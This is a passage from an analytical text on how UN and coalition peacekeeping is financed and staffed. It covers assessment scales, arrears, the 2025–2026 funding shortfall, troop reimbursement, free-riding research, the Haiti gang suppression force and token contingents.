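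Bargaining also affects how the money is divided. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the Bahamas belong to the level that gets no discount, but for 2025 to 2027 the Assembly made an exception and gave them a 7.5 per cent discount, which the permanent members pay for.

At the other end of the scale, Bangladesh owes 0.001 per cent, or about $51,000 of a $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget. The financial scale does not count the more than 4,000 soldiers Bangladesh had in peace operations in 2025 (Defense News, *Peacekeeping troop numbers fall to lowest in at least 25 years*, 2026).

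### Other ways to divide the bill

A new treaty organisation can borrow the UN's formula for dividing costs among its members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members of the OPCW pay according to the UN's regular scale, adjusted for differences in membership between the two organisations. The IAEA's statute lets its members set their own scale, guided by the principles the UN uses. Borrowing the formula avoids a long negotiation, but every state that stays out raises the share paid by those that join. If the absent states account for 20 per cent of the UN scale, a member with a UN share of 8 per cent has to pay 10 per cent of the new organisation's budget.

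The chemical weapons treaty also charges some costs to the states responsible for them. A state that owns chemical weapons has to pay to destroy them and, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise, to have inspectors verify the destruction. A country that never had such weapons therefore doesn't have to pay to destroy another country's. But a poor state with a large stockpile may be unable to afford its own disarmament, and its neighbours may then prefer to pay rather than wait.

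The simplest formula is an equal split, which Egypt, Israel and the United States use for the Sinai force's budget. If they divided it in proportion to their UN regular rates, the United States would pay 96.5 per cent, Israel 2.7 and Egypt 0.8. Egypt pays about 42 times as much as it would by the UN's measure of capacity to pay. An equal split makes more sense as a division by benefit, because a war in the Sinai would harm Egypt and Israel far more than the United States. It also gives Egypt and Israel a stake in keeping the force's costs down, and limits the loss to a third of the budget if one of the three states stops paying.

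A voluntary trust fund needs no formula for dividing the cost. States can start one quickly, and a government that dislikes the mission doesn't have to contribute. But the organisers don't know how much money will come or when, as the slow payment of pledges for Haiti showed. A state also usually owes nothing if it fails to pay a pledge, whereas it still owes an unpaid assessed contribution the following year.

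### Do the large states pay for the small ones?

Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts that large states will carry more than their share of peacekeeping. Shimizu and Sandler (2002), in *Peacekeeping and Burden-Sharing, 1994-2000*, updated earlier analyses with Kendall's tau, which measures how closely countries' rank by national product matches their rank by peacekeeping burden. For each pair of countries, the test checks whether the one with the larger national product also bears the heavier burden. Tau is the number of pairs that fit this pattern minus the number that don't, divided by the total number of pairs.

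Suppose four countries, listed from the largest economy to the smallest, spend 1.0, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.6 per cent of their income on peacekeeping. The larger economy spends the larger share in five of the six pairs and the smaller share in one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 would mean that the share always rose with the size of the economy, and a tau near 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

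Shimizu and Sandler examined NATO members and a broader group of the main supporters of peacekeeping. They looked at UN-led missions alone and at UN-led and other missions combined. The distinction matters because a positive tau is weak evidence of free-riding in UN missions. The UN's formula cuts India's peacekeeping rate to a fifth of its regular rate and raises the American rate by 19 per cent. Large rich states would therefore tend to bear a heavier burden even if every member paid in full and none would have spent more without partners. Outside the UN, governments are freer to decide what they pay, so the pattern of payments is better evidence of what they want.

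Sandler (2017), in *International Peacekeeping Operations*, a review of this research, reports that private benefits matter especially in funding missions that the UN does not lead, and that they also drive troop contributions. A treaty organisation that relied on voluntary money could therefore expect to raise it easily for enforcement near rich, interested states and to struggle elsewhere. An assessed budget can fund enforcement that no single government cares much about, if members pay their shares.

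A study of burden sharing has to count what states pay as well as what they are billed, because the two can differ greatly. The United States was billed for the largest share of the UN regular budget in 2025, but it paid nothing that year, according to the Better World Campaign, an American advocacy group.

### The penalty for not paying

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception for a state that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. In 2024 the Committee on Contributions recommended exceptions for Comoros, Sao Tome and Principe, and Somalia, whose assessments are all at or close to the minimum rate.

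The two-year limit lets a large payer build up a large debt before it faces any penalty. At the rates and budgets of 2026, the United States owes about $2.1 billion a year, so it could fall almost $4.2 billion behind before losing its vote in the General Assembly. A government can also stay just below the limit permanently by paying a little at the right time. And the penalty does not affect a permanent member's vote or veto in the Security Council, where a handful of states decide on enforcement.

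Members have also disputed whether they owe peacekeeping money at all. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN forces they considered improperly authorised. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs of the forces in Egypt and the Congo were expenses of the organisation, which the General Assembly could charge to its members.

The opinion answered the legal question, but the members that had refused to pay still did not pay. By 1964 Soviet arrears had passed the two-year limit in Article 19, and the Assembly avoided formal votes for nearly all of its session so that it would not have to decide whether the Soviet Union could still vote. In 1965 the United States, which had pressed for the penalty, gave up and reserved for itself the same freedom to withhold payment. The other members could have enforced Article 19, but they valued Soviet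 participation more than the arrears, and a state in that position is very hard to punish.

*UN peacekeeping in crisis* (Adebajo, 2026) draws the same conclusion about present-day arrears from a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, and finds that the UN has few ways, if any, to make members pay. Most members do at least agree on what they owe. According to a United Nations press release, a committee of the Assembly approved the 2025–2027 scale by 151 votes to 5 (Belarus, Comoros, Nicaragua, Russia and Sudan), with one abstention. The United States did not vote against it, but then stopped paying its regular dues.

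### The cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

Unpaid amounts vary a good deal within a year because the UN sends out new regular-budget bills each January. The figures below come from Global Issues' *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025), press releases about UN financial briefings, and India's statement to the Assembly's budget committee, as reported in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

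| | Regular budget unpaid | Peacekeeping unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $2.4bn | $2.7bn |
| Autumn 2025 | $1.87bn | $3.7bn |
| Autumn 2026 | $1.46bn | $4.1bn |

The regular budget improved between the two autumns, partly because the United States paid $725 million in September 2026. One state still owed more than 90 per cent of what remained unpaid. The United States paid only $102 million for peacekeeping that month, and the peacekeeping debt kept growing. Two states, which the Indian delegate did not name, owed about 88 per cent of it. By the end of September, 141 members had paid their assessments in full, five more than a year before. The shortage therefore comes from a few very large debts rather than from non-payment by most members.

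In July 2025, UN peacekeeping began its budget year $2 billion short of the $5.6 billion it had expected, according to The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026). In response, the UN cut spending on its missions by 15 per cent and personnel by about a quarter. This meant sending home 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police from 11 missions, according to a senior official quoted in TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall*.

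The UN would have found it hard to save 15 per cent without cutting spending on troops and police. According to *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*, civilian staff accounted for about 26 per cent of the approved mission budgets, and operating costs such as transport and buildings for 28 per cent. The remaining 46 per cent mostly pays for troops and police. To leave that share alone, the UN would have had to cut more than a quarter of everything else, including the vehicles and aircraft that the troops depend on.

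Peace operations, including those outside the UN, had 78,633 personnel in total at the end of 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Defense News and The National. That was 17 per cent fewer than a year earlier and about half the number in 2016. The institute attributes the 2025 cuts mainly to late and unpaid contributions to the UN. Funding shortfalls explain less of the longer decline, which had gone on for over a decade. Veto threats by permanent members of the Security Council also limited missions, and American pressure led the Council to end the one in Lebanon.

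The Assembly responded partly by reducing the bills. In July 2026 it approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10 per cent below the previous one. Navarro argues that cuts like this address only spending, not unpaid contributions. If a state refuses to pay its 26 per cent, a budget 10 per cent smaller will still be 26 per cent short. Fewer dollars will be missing, but the states that pay in full will get less peacekeeping than they had agreed to fund.

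### How unpaid dues became refunds

Until recently, the UN's own accounting made the shortage worse. A 75-year-old rule required it to return unspent money to its members, including those in arrears, as credits against later bills. When the UN left part of its budget unspent because the money had never arrived, it still had to issue credits for that part.

Suppose the four states in the ceiling example owe 40, 36, 18 and 6 towards a budget of 100, and the largest pays nothing. The organisation collects 60 and spends 60. It then has to treat the missing 40 as a saving and credit it to all four states in the same proportions, with 16 going to the largest and 24 to the other three. The largest state's debt falls from 40 to 24 without it paying anything. The other three can deduct their 24 from their next bills, so the organisation will have even less cash the following year.

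In June 2026 the Assembly agreed to change the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent money only when it has the cash. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN would otherwise have given up about $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026 and another $900 million in July 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the change to keeping a boat afloat long enough to reach the coast without repairing it. The change also stopped the UN from rewarding states that don't pay, which may matter more in the long run than the cash.

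### Late payment and free-riding

A state can pay everything it owes and still cause trouble by paying late. China paid $641.4 million towards the UN's regular budget in September 2026. Judging by India's payment of $35.18 million in February for a 1.106 per cent share, that was roughly China's whole bill for the year. Members are supposed to pay within 30 days, but only 55 did so in 2026. Until the late payments arrive, the UN has to use its reserves or slow its work. By the autumn of 2025 it had borrowed all of its Working Capital Fund, the reserve for such gaps. In effect, the members who pay on time give late payers an interest-free loan through the UN.

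Whether the United States was free-riding is harder to say. According to TRT World, the White House proposed ending all American funding for UN peacekeeping in 2026, citing failures in Mali, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the United States really wanted those missions to close, it was not relying on others to keep them going, and it would presumably have spent nothing on them anyway. The charge of free-riding would fit better if it withheld money from a mission it still wanted and expected other states to cover the shortfall. In either case, the United States broke its obligation to pay under the Charter. That breach is easy to establish because the UN knows exactly what each member owes and has paid.

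## Recruiting personnel and equipment

The UN sets the amount of money each member must pay, but it cannot require members to supply soldiers, and those that pay the most usually send few. Bove and Elia (2011) report in *Supplying Peace* that the ten countries that provided about 80 per cent of the money for UN missions between 1999 and 2009 provided less than 10 per cent of the personnel.

### From mandate to deployment

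Recruitment starts when the Security Council adopts a mandate, which sets the mission's tasks and usually its authorised strength. UN staff normally visit the country beforehand to estimate what the mission will need. The Council may revise the authorised strength many times. Passmore, Shannon and Hart, in *Rallying the Troops*, count at least 11 changes for the missions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1999 and 2014.

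Planners turn the total into a list of units, such as infantry battalions, engineers, a field hospital and helicopters. A mission can be close to full strength and still lack something essential, because 800 extra infantry cannot replace a helicopter unit. Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *Broadening the Base of United Nations Troop- and Police-Contributing Countries*, report that the UN has more trouble obtaining specialised units than other organisations do, partly because it relies more on countries with limited military capacity.

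UN officials then send requests to governments, often through their diplomats in New York, and many requests go no further. Bellamy and Williams draw on studies of sixteen countries. Some of these studies found that officials in national capitals did not know about the UN's lists of missing units, or even that its missions had gaps. If the first office to look at a request advises against it, the request may get no further review. The supply of troops is also smaller than the size of the world's armies suggests. One estimate put the maximum number of soldiers available for peacekeeping at about 210,000, since many armies rely on conscripts and soldiers need time to train and rest between tours. At the time, the UN was trying to keep about 120,000 peacekeepers in the field, while NATO, the European Union and the African Union recruited from the same armies.

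After a government pledges a unit, UN staff inspect the unit's training and equipment, and the government and the UN sign an agreement on what the unit will bring and what the UN will pay. A battalion with half its vehicles out of order may have to wait for repairs or replacements. It then needs transport by sea or air, permission to bring in its weapons, and a camp.

An invented mission shows how the losses add up:

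| Stage | Personnel left | Lost at this stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners estimate the need | 6,000 | – | – |
| The Council authorises a force | 5,000 | 1,000 | Members want a cheaper mission |
| Governments pledge troops | 4,600 | 400 | Too few governments agree |
| Units pass inspection | 4,000 | 600 | Vehicles or training fall short |
| Units arrive within a year | 3,400 | 600 | Transport and camps are not ready |

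The mission is officially short of 1,600 people, or 32 per cent of its authorised strength, but it is short of 2,600, or 43 per cent, when measured against what the planners thought it needed. The table also offers some evidence about free-riding. Governments that never pledge may be leaving the work to others, whereas a unit that fails inspection suggests a lack of means. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that regrets its pledge can be slow to repair its vehicles and so fail inspection.

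UN missions since 1990 have fallen short of their authorised strength by 21.6 per cent in an average month, according to Passmore and colleagues. The gap was 17.0 per cent for troops and 30.3 per cent for police, who are probably harder to spare because most have daily work at home. In the Congo, the Security Council tried to line up troops before approving full deployment, but the UN did not secure a force able to deal with the violence until late 2003, four years after the mission began.

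### What the UN pays for a soldier

The UN pays governments a flat monthly amount for each soldier, regardless of what the soldier costs them, and reimburses them separately for major equipment. The rate per soldier stayed at $1,028 for about a decade after 2002 and had risen to $1,448 by July 2022. In June 2026 the General Assembly's budget committee approved a single updated rate, but the UN press release on the meeting does not include the amount.

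A soldier brings in $1,448 a month, or $17,376 a year. That is more than six times the average income per person in Bangladesh and about a fifth of the American average. These averages are only a rough guide to military costs, but an American recruit's basic pay was about $2,300 a month in 2025, before housing, medical care or deployment abroad.

Suppose, using invented figures, that deploying a soldier costs a poorer state an extra $900 a month and a richer one $4,000. With a battalion of 850, the poorer state gains about $5.6 million a year from the UN's reimbursement and the richer one loses $26 million. If the poorer state's costs rise by 5 per cent a year and the UN's rate stays fixed, its gain disappears after about ten years. Passmore and colleagues note that military pay in a number of developing countries did in fact rise faster than the UN's rate.

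The UN also pays late. Passmore and colleagues mention UN debts of $80 million to India and $54 million to Ethiopia. If the UN paid six months late in the example, the poorer state would have to find about $4.6 million until then. When large members don't pay their assessments, the countries that sent troops cover part of the shortage.

### Why governments send troops or refuse

Richer states sent many peacekeepers until the mid-1990s. Yun attributes the later decline largely to the crises in Somalia, Bosnia and Rwanda, after which Western governments mostly stopped contributing to the UN's more dangerous missions. European states have since preferred to deploy through NATO or the European Union. Bellamy and Williams find that Western governments will usually send substantial forces only if they keep direct operational control, which was also Ridgway's concern in 1947. A government that distrusts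 UN commanders can pay its assessment, which it owes anyway, without placing its soldiers under their command.

It can make sense for some states to pay while others send troops, since a dollar buys more soldiers in a poor country. But states that only pay do not share the danger. Guatemala's representative at the UN called the separation between those who order missions, those who pay for them and those who serve in them "an accident waiting to happen".

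Governments also send troops for political reasons. A contribution can bring prestige, posts at mission headquarters and a better chance of election to the Security Council. Rwanda, which had suffered its own genocide, concentrated its UN peacekeepers in Sudan mainly because of the mass killing of civilians there, according to Bellamy and Williams. Governments that want prestige at low risk tend to choose safer missions. In the 1990s, UN missions in Angola and Haiti attracted more offers than they needed.

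Armies have their own interests in peacekeeping. Service abroad gave the forces of Argentina and Uruguay a respectable role after the Cold War, which helped protect them from deeper budget cuts. A civilian government may also want to keep its officers busy outside the country. In Turkey, by contrast, the army's career system offered few rewards for UN service. Other armies worry that peacekeeping will leave their soldiers less prepared for war.

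Domestic politics usually matters through its effect on the head of government, who decides what to contribute in almost every country. Of the sixteen countries, only Japan had a parliament with significant independent influence. Fear of casualties discourages leaders from contributing, especially when the mission has little to do with national defence. But in many countries nobody seriously raises the question. Officials in some of them told researchers that the UN had never pressed them for more, so a small contribution did them no diplomatic harm.

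### Evidence on who contributes

In their theory, Bove and Elia compare a government's prospects with and without taking part. In a simplified version, peace is worth V to the government, continued war is worth nothing, and taking part costs C. The chance of peace is p if the government does not take part and q if it does, so it should take part only if (q − p)V is greater than C.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to a government and joining a mission costs it 15. If strong partners already give the mission a 0.6 chance of success and joining would raise it to 0.7, joining is worth 10, so the government free-rides and does not join. If weak partners give the mission a 0.3 chance and joining would raise it to 0.5, joining is worth 20, so the government joins. A payment that cut its cost from 15 to 9 would persuade it to join in both cases.

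Bove and Elia tested what drives contributions using data on 102 states and 45 operations from 1999 to 2009. They first estimated which states joined UN missions, then how many troops participants sent to UN and other missions. Poorer states were generally more likely to join UN missions and sent more troops to them. States were also more likely to join if they were near the conflict, and they sent larger contingents to more intense conflicts. When many people were displaced, states were more likely to take part but did not consistently send more soldiers.

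Countries with larger armies sent more troops to UN missions. In other missions, army size made no clear difference, and national income had a less consistent effect. This pattern fits the idea that reimbursement attracts countries with plenty of inexpensive soldiers, because most of the other missions offered no comparable payment.

The study accounts for inability better than for free-riding. It includes the size of each army and the number of missions a state already supports. The likelihood of joining another mission rises with that number up to a turning point of about five to nine missions, depending on the version of the model, and then falls. The fall looks like the effect of a limit on available troops. But Bove and Elia did not measure how much each government expected its partners to do, which p represents. They also left out every state that sent no soldiers to any operation in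 the period. This sensibly excluded countries without armies, but it also excluded any state that free-rode completely.

Passmore and colleagues at the University of Colorado looked for free-riding in 21 UN missions in 13 African countries from 1990 to 2010. They measured each mission's monthly shortfall, which is the number of personnel authorised minus the number present. The average shortfall was just under 1,500 people, and the predicted shortfall was about 335 larger with 55 contributing countries than with about 37. They argue that each government gains less influence and credit when it shares a mission with more partners, so it has less reason to send extra people.

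The causation could also run the other way, because the UN asks more governments to contribute when a mission is short of troops. Passmore and colleagues used the number of contributors from the month before, but recruitment often takes much longer than a month. They also measured the shortfall in people instead of as a percentage, so a 10 per cent shortfall counts as 1,000 people in a mission authorised at 10,000 but only 200 in one authorised at 2,000. Larger missions probably have more contributors too. Comparing each mission with itself over time removes permanent differences in size, but not changes in size as missions grow.

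Their finding about neighbours is weaker still. Having five neighbouring countries with a record of peacekeeping, rather than three, went with a shortfall about 848 personnel larger, which they take as a sign that neighbours wait for one another. But the comparison is across countries, and a large country such as the Congo has both many neighbours and a large mission. Foreign investment in the country at war went with a slightly smaller shortfall, by about 114 people, but trade had no clear effect.

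The Colorado study does not distinguish free-riding from inability to contribute, because it does not measure how many troops each government could have spared. In its data, a state whose only trained battalion is abroad looks the same as one that keeps five idle battalions at home. A better test would record which units each army had ready and check whether it sent them after a large partner withdrew.

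### Buying partners for a coalition

Some governments pay others directly to join an operation. In *Buying Allies* (2019), the political scientist Marina Henke studied this practice in seven operations, from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia, using archives and interviews. She calls the states that care most about an operation "pivotal" and finds that they provide most of the payments. The United States played this role in the 1991 Gulf War, France in Mali and South Africa in Burundi.

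A pivotal state may cover deployment costs, such as transport, or offer something unrelated, such as debt relief or a trade agreement. Even a generous payment can cost it less than sending its own troops. In the battalion example, sending a soldier would cost the richer state about $2,550 a month after the UN's reimbursement. If it instead pays its partner $1,500 a month for each soldier, on top of what the UN pays, it saves about $1,050 a month for every soldier of its own who stays home. It may also gain legitimacy from having more countries in the coalition.

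Henke expects payments to go mainly to states that lack the means to deploy, states whose participation the pivotal state considers critical, and opportunistic states that see a chance to bargain. Her approach therefore distinguishes inability from unwillingness in principle, but a government that owns enough aircraft can claim to lack the means, and the paying state may not know that the claim is false. Henke chose seven prominent operations to show that payments occur across very different coalitions, so her cases cannot show how often coalitions need them. Governments try to keep the deals secret, and she treats her conclusions about the more recent ones as tentative.

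One of the rewards she lists is sanctions relief. If the main enforcer of one treaty recruits a country by lifting sanctions imposed for breaching another, it strengthens the first treaty but weakens the second.

### Haiti

The Security Council authorised the Kenya-led security mission in Haiti in October 2023, and the first Kenyan police officers arrived in June 2024. Isaac and Morland reported for Reuters, in *Kenyan police arrive in Haiti in first deployment since UN expands mandate*, that the mission had 980 personnel by December 2025, 39 per cent of the planned 2,500. Its voluntary trust fund had received $113 million, while the mission needed an estimated $800 million a year. Canada had given about $63 million and the United States $15 million, though the US government said it had spent over $1 billion supporting the mission directly. It also said it would no longer bear most of the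 cost.

On 30 September 2025 the Council approved a larger Gang Suppression Force to replace the mission. According to The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026), the vote was 12 to none, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. Associated Press' *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026) gives the force's authorised strength as 5,550 and describes a new UN office that provides food, fuel, housing, medical care and transport. The UN's peacekeeping budget pays for this office, so even members that abstained must help finance it. But the force is not a UN peacekeeping mission, and its personnel still come from voluntary offers.

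Recruitment looked much better at first. Diario Libre's *Fuerza contra pandillas afirma que ya opera en Haití para apoyar seguridad* (2026) reported a plan to deploy the first contingents in April 2026 and the rest by October. In April the UN's envoy said that pledges already exceeded the 5,500 personnel sought, according to an Associated Press report carried by 24 Chasa, *Нова международна мисия срещу престъпни групировки в Хаити набира подкрепа*. He now expected everyone to arrive between the autumn and the end of the year.

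Most of the pledged personnel did not arrive on time. In late September the American ambassador said just over 1,500 were in Haiti and another 4,000 would follow in the coming months, as Al Momento's *ONU renueva el mandato de la fuerza contra pandillas en Haití* reported. Radio Generation's *Chadian troops arrive in Haiti to boost force fighting gangs* describes trouble moving equipment, some of which had to be flown in at considerable cost. The Council extended the force's mandate to 31 March 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026).

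Infobae's *El Salvador refuerza su presencia en la ofensiva contra las bandas* (2026) reports that the force had 2,181 personnel from seven countries by 23 November 2026. That was again 39 per cent of the authorised strength, which was now much larger. El Salvador had also sent more than 2,000 soldiers after gangs ambushed four of its troops on 18 October. Infobae lists these soldiers in addition to the 2,181. If they count towards the force, it had reached about 75 per cent of its authorised strength.

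Governments had already offered enough people and the trouble came in getting them there, so the delays after April do not look like simple free-riding. But a pledge requires little of a government until the soldiers leave, so some may have promised more readily than they meant to deliver. Casualties also don't always drive contributors away. El Salvador sent reinforcements when its own soldiers came under attack, which suggests that national motives brought in more troops that autumn than the Council's general appeals had.

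### Does paying for troops buy poor performance?

Bove and Elia cite critics who argue that some UN contingents share the faults of mercenary armies, including corruption, loyalty to somebody else and reluctance to take necessary risks. The flat reimbursement rate adds to the problem, because a government makes more money if it sends cheap, badly trained soldiers, and nothing obliges it to spend the profit on better equipment. Henke warns that paid partners have had problems with commitment and discipline, and that a government might use its place in a coalition to extract further concessions instead of trying to end the fighting.

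Passmore and colleagues doubt that reimbursement is the main motive. They note that between 2000 and 2010 Pakistan had on average 5 per cent of its military in peacekeeping and Bangladesh 1.2 per cent, and argue that governments seeking profit would have sent many more soldiers. This argument is useful but not decisive, because a government can send only as many soldiers as the UN will take.

The money matters more to countries with small defence budgets. Bangladesh's 4,000 soldiers would bring in about $70 million a year at the 2022 rate, before costs, or roughly 2 per cent of its defence budget of more than $3 billion. The same payment would be 35 per cent of a $200 million budget. A small army can come to depend on this money, and its government may then hesitate to withdraw a contingent that performs badly.

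It is unclear whether payment makes contingents more cautious. Bove and Elia found that states sent more troops to UN missions where more peacekeepers had died, which is inconsistent with governments avoiding all danger for the sake of profit. But a government can send soldiers to a dangerous place without letting them take risks there, and the study did not measure what soldiers did after they arrived.

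The objection about motives is weaker than the one about performance, because a government's motives don't determine the quality of the units it sends. A government that wants revenue may still send a good engineering unit. Bad motives matter more if the payments strengthen an army that threatens its own civilian government, or reward rulers whom the paying states would otherwise sanction.

Paying less would leave the poorer states that supply most of the troops with less money to train and equip them, so it would not solve the performance problem. It makes more sense to tie payment to the troops and equipment that actually arrive. Since 2013 the UN has been able to reduce its payments for troops when a contingent's major equipment is missing or broken. An enforcement force could go further by paying a higher rate for units that pass a demanding inspection and withholding part of the money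 until the tour ends. That would give governments a reason to send prepared soldiers, but it would do little if those governments also ordered their soldiers to stay on base.

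## Judging very small contributions

An inspection can show whether a battalion is fit for its task, but most states that join a UN mission send far fewer troops than a battalion. In *Token Forces*, Coleman and Li (2022) try to explain how tiny contingents became the usual way of taking part. They open with the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 48 states had troops in December 2020. Ten of them supplied 93 per cent of its 12,758 troops. Another 35 supplied 200 between them, an average of fewer than six each, and the other three fell in between. In the Central African Republic, 32 of the 50 contributors supplied 168 of the mission's 11,457 military personnel.

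A token contribution is a contingent too small to carry out a military or inspection task by itself. Coleman and Li needed a measurable definition, so they called any contingent of fewer than 40 troops, roughly a platoon, a token force. Bellamy and Williams use the same cutoff but exclude specialised teams, because a few people who can clear mines may add a great deal to a mission. Any such cutoff is arbitrary for contingents close to it. Luxembourg's 44 soldiers in Korea would have been just above it, though there were almost 7,000 Americans for each of them.

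### How tiny contingents became normal

Coleman and Li combined a dataset of troop contributions to UN missions up to 2018 with 203 interviews of UN officials, peacekeepers and people from ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. In UBC Political Science's *Q&A with Prof. Katharina Coleman & Prof. Xiaojun Li on new book*, they date most of the growth in token forces to between 1999 and 2005. Token forces have made up about 60 per cent of contributions since then. Coleman's earlier count for August 2011, which Bellamy and Williams report, was a little higher. Of 322 contributions, 220 had fewer than 40 people and 179 had fewer than ten.

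Lack of means does not explain most very small contributions. In 2011, only 8 per cent of contributing states were in a single mission. The others spread their people over several, usually with a handful in each, so many could have sent a larger group to one mission.

The share of token forces can rise without governments becoming less willing to contribute. After 2015 the number of UN troops fell by more than 30 per cent. Most token contributors stayed, while the large ones had to shrink, some to token size. A table of troop numbers doesn't show whether a state sending 30 people chose that number or had sent 800 until the UN cut its contingent.

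Coleman first noticed token forces because they contradicted a common explanation, that states intervene through international organisations to share the burden. Most of the partners shared hardly any of it. The book's explanation is that governments regard force as more legitimate when many states take part. An organiser therefore has a reason to accept even a tiny contingent, and once it has accepted a few, other governments learn that they can offer the same, so a system of token forces develops without anyone planning it. UN officials adapted by steering small contributors into posts as staff officers, who work at headquarters, or as military observers.

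*Token Forces* (2024), a review in *International Peacekeeping*, finds the account of the UN officials' reasoning more convincing than the account of how the practice spread among states. The timing fits learning, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the UN was setting up many new missions in those years and had more posts to offer.

A government gains a lot from sending a few officers. It can attend meetings on the mission, see information outsiders do not get, and join the General Assembly's special committee on peacekeeping. Its officers may earn much higher allowances than ordinary peacekeepers. In Europe and North America, politicians can tell voters who like the UN that their country is still contributing, while putting few lives at risk.

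A state gets almost all of these private benefits by sending its first officer. Unlike the training in the earlier example of three states, they don't grow with the size of the contingent, because a state gets the same seat at a meeting for sending five people as for sending 500. Such benefits lead many states to join a mission but give them almost no reason to send more people.

The UN also has little power to press states that make token contributions to give more. Coleman and Li found NATO far better at getting states to contribute more than a token amount, as it did in Afghanistan. This is probably because NATO members need one another's protection, whereas a government risks very little by disappointing a UN official.

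### Four contingents that look alike

A contribution is a gesture if the operation would run the same way without it. Bolivia's offer in the Korean War is a good example. Time magazine reported that by the summer of 1950 states had promised about 27,000 fighting men, and Bolivia's share was 30 officers. Officers without soldiers cannot hold a position, and Bolivia is not on the list of states with fighting or hospital units in Korea that Hickerson later gave in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*. The offer still had some value, because Bolivia had publicly taken a side.

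A specialist team can be very small and still fill a gap in the operation. Denmark, Norway, Sweden, India and Italy sent hospital units to Korea. According to Merchant (1950), in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had listed Italy among the countries whose ground troops they did not want. A country whose ground troops would be a hindrance could therefore still help in another role. A specialist team's usefulness depends on which units the mission lacks, so a tenth field hospital may add less than a first interpreter.

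Staff officers are harder to classify. Japan withdrew its engineers from the UN mission in South Sudan in 2017 but kept four staff officers at the mission's headquarters. Dorussen names Japan and the United States as large states that provide only token forces, though neither lacks soldiers. A government with a few officers at headquarters can follow an operation closely at little risk, but those officers may also do necessary work, since someone has to fill the posts. Coleman and Li find that token forces generally add little to what a mission can do, but they treat senior staff officers as a possible, though disputed, exception.

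The International Peace Institute (2020) found that UN officials valued European and Canadian staff officers for their professionalism and training. That is favourable evidence, but officials who want a government to keep contributing have a reason to praise its officers. It would help to know whether officers stay long enough to learn the job, and whether the mission chose them for their skills or to give their countries a post.

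Luxembourg sent only a platoon to Korea, but this was a serious effort for a small state. Joseph Wagner, who served in it, says in Korean War Memorials' *Luxembourg* that his country could not afford a large force with its own command and supplies. The soldiers were all volunteers, and they faced the same fighting as the Belgians. Korean War Memorials' *South Korea* lists two killed and thirteen wounded among the 85 Luxembourgers who served, a casualty rate of 18 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the 3,172 Belgians.

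Luxembourg's contribution in Korea may not have been a "full effort". Over the whole deployment, it sent about 2.8 soldiers for every ten thousand inhabitants, compared with about 3.6 for its partner, Belgium. According to the United Nations Command, Luxembourg's first platoon served from January to August 1951 and its second from March 1952 to January 1953. The gap between them suggests that the country was near the limit of what it could organise, but the government may instead have lost interest. The number of trained soldiers who stayed at home would be better evidence.

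### What small contingents cost and what they bring

Each contingent needs somebody to arrange its supplies, translate its orders and deal with its government, and much of this work is the same for ten people as for 500. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 15 other people's time. A battalion of 800 then adds a net 785 people to the mission, a platoon of 40 adds 25, and a group of ten takes up more time than it contributes. The 35 token forces in the Congo mission averaged 5.7 people. If each took up the time of only six others, accepting them would have lost the mission working hours. The real burden may have been lighter, because a staff officer joins an existing office and needs no separate supply line.

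Language and training matter most when several nationalities fight together. The commander of the UN force in Lebanon told the Security Council in 2012 that battalions from a single country worked best. He thought mixed battalions were manageable if each country sent a company of about 150 troops, and recommended smaller contributions only for specific tasks. Coleman and Li also warn that token forces can bring tensions between countries into operational units and increase the number of governments that want a say in the mission's policy.

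Risk also becomes more uneven. When the Security Council gives a mission a more dangerous military task, the few states with large contingents have to carry it out, and most of them have no seat on the Council. The 35 token contributors in the Congo could support a tougher mandate while putting almost none of their own soldiers at risk.

Despite these costs, having many contributing countries can make an operation look less like one country's war and can win it support from the governments that sent people. Small teams sometimes bring rare skills, but an operation can also waste good people. Underuse of their assets and skills was one of the main complaints that the International Peace Institute heard from European and Canadian contributors.

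Supporters also say that a small contribution can lead to a larger one. Bellamy and Williams advise new contributors to start with a few observers or police officers and build towards a battalion, but they claim only that token forces "may" work as a stepping stone. Testing this would mean following states for a decade after their first small contribution and comparing them with similar states that stayed out. The larger European contribution to the UN's mission in Mali looked for a time like a return to peacekeeping, but it ended in withdrawals that governments announced in mid-2022.

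Researchers have measured how common token forces are much better than they have measured the effects of those forces. The Colorado finding that missions with more contributors had larger shortfalls is relevant, but it doesn't separate very small contingents from large ones. Dorussen wanted *Token Forces* to analyze the effects of tokenism more deeply, and evidence on the burden of coordination in particular still comes from interviews and commanders' testimony.

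The best evidence on legitimacy comes from comparing cases. In *Allies That Count*, reviewed by McInnis (2018), Olivier Schmitt studied junior partners in the 1991 Gulf War, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. He concluded that the most useful partners were well equipped, worked easily with the rest of the force and had high political standing. A partner's standing may add more to legitimacy than an increase in the number of partners. On this view, an organiser that already has 30 small contributors should try to persuade one respected sceptic to join, even with a modest force, rather than look for another small contributor.

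### A minimum size for Korea

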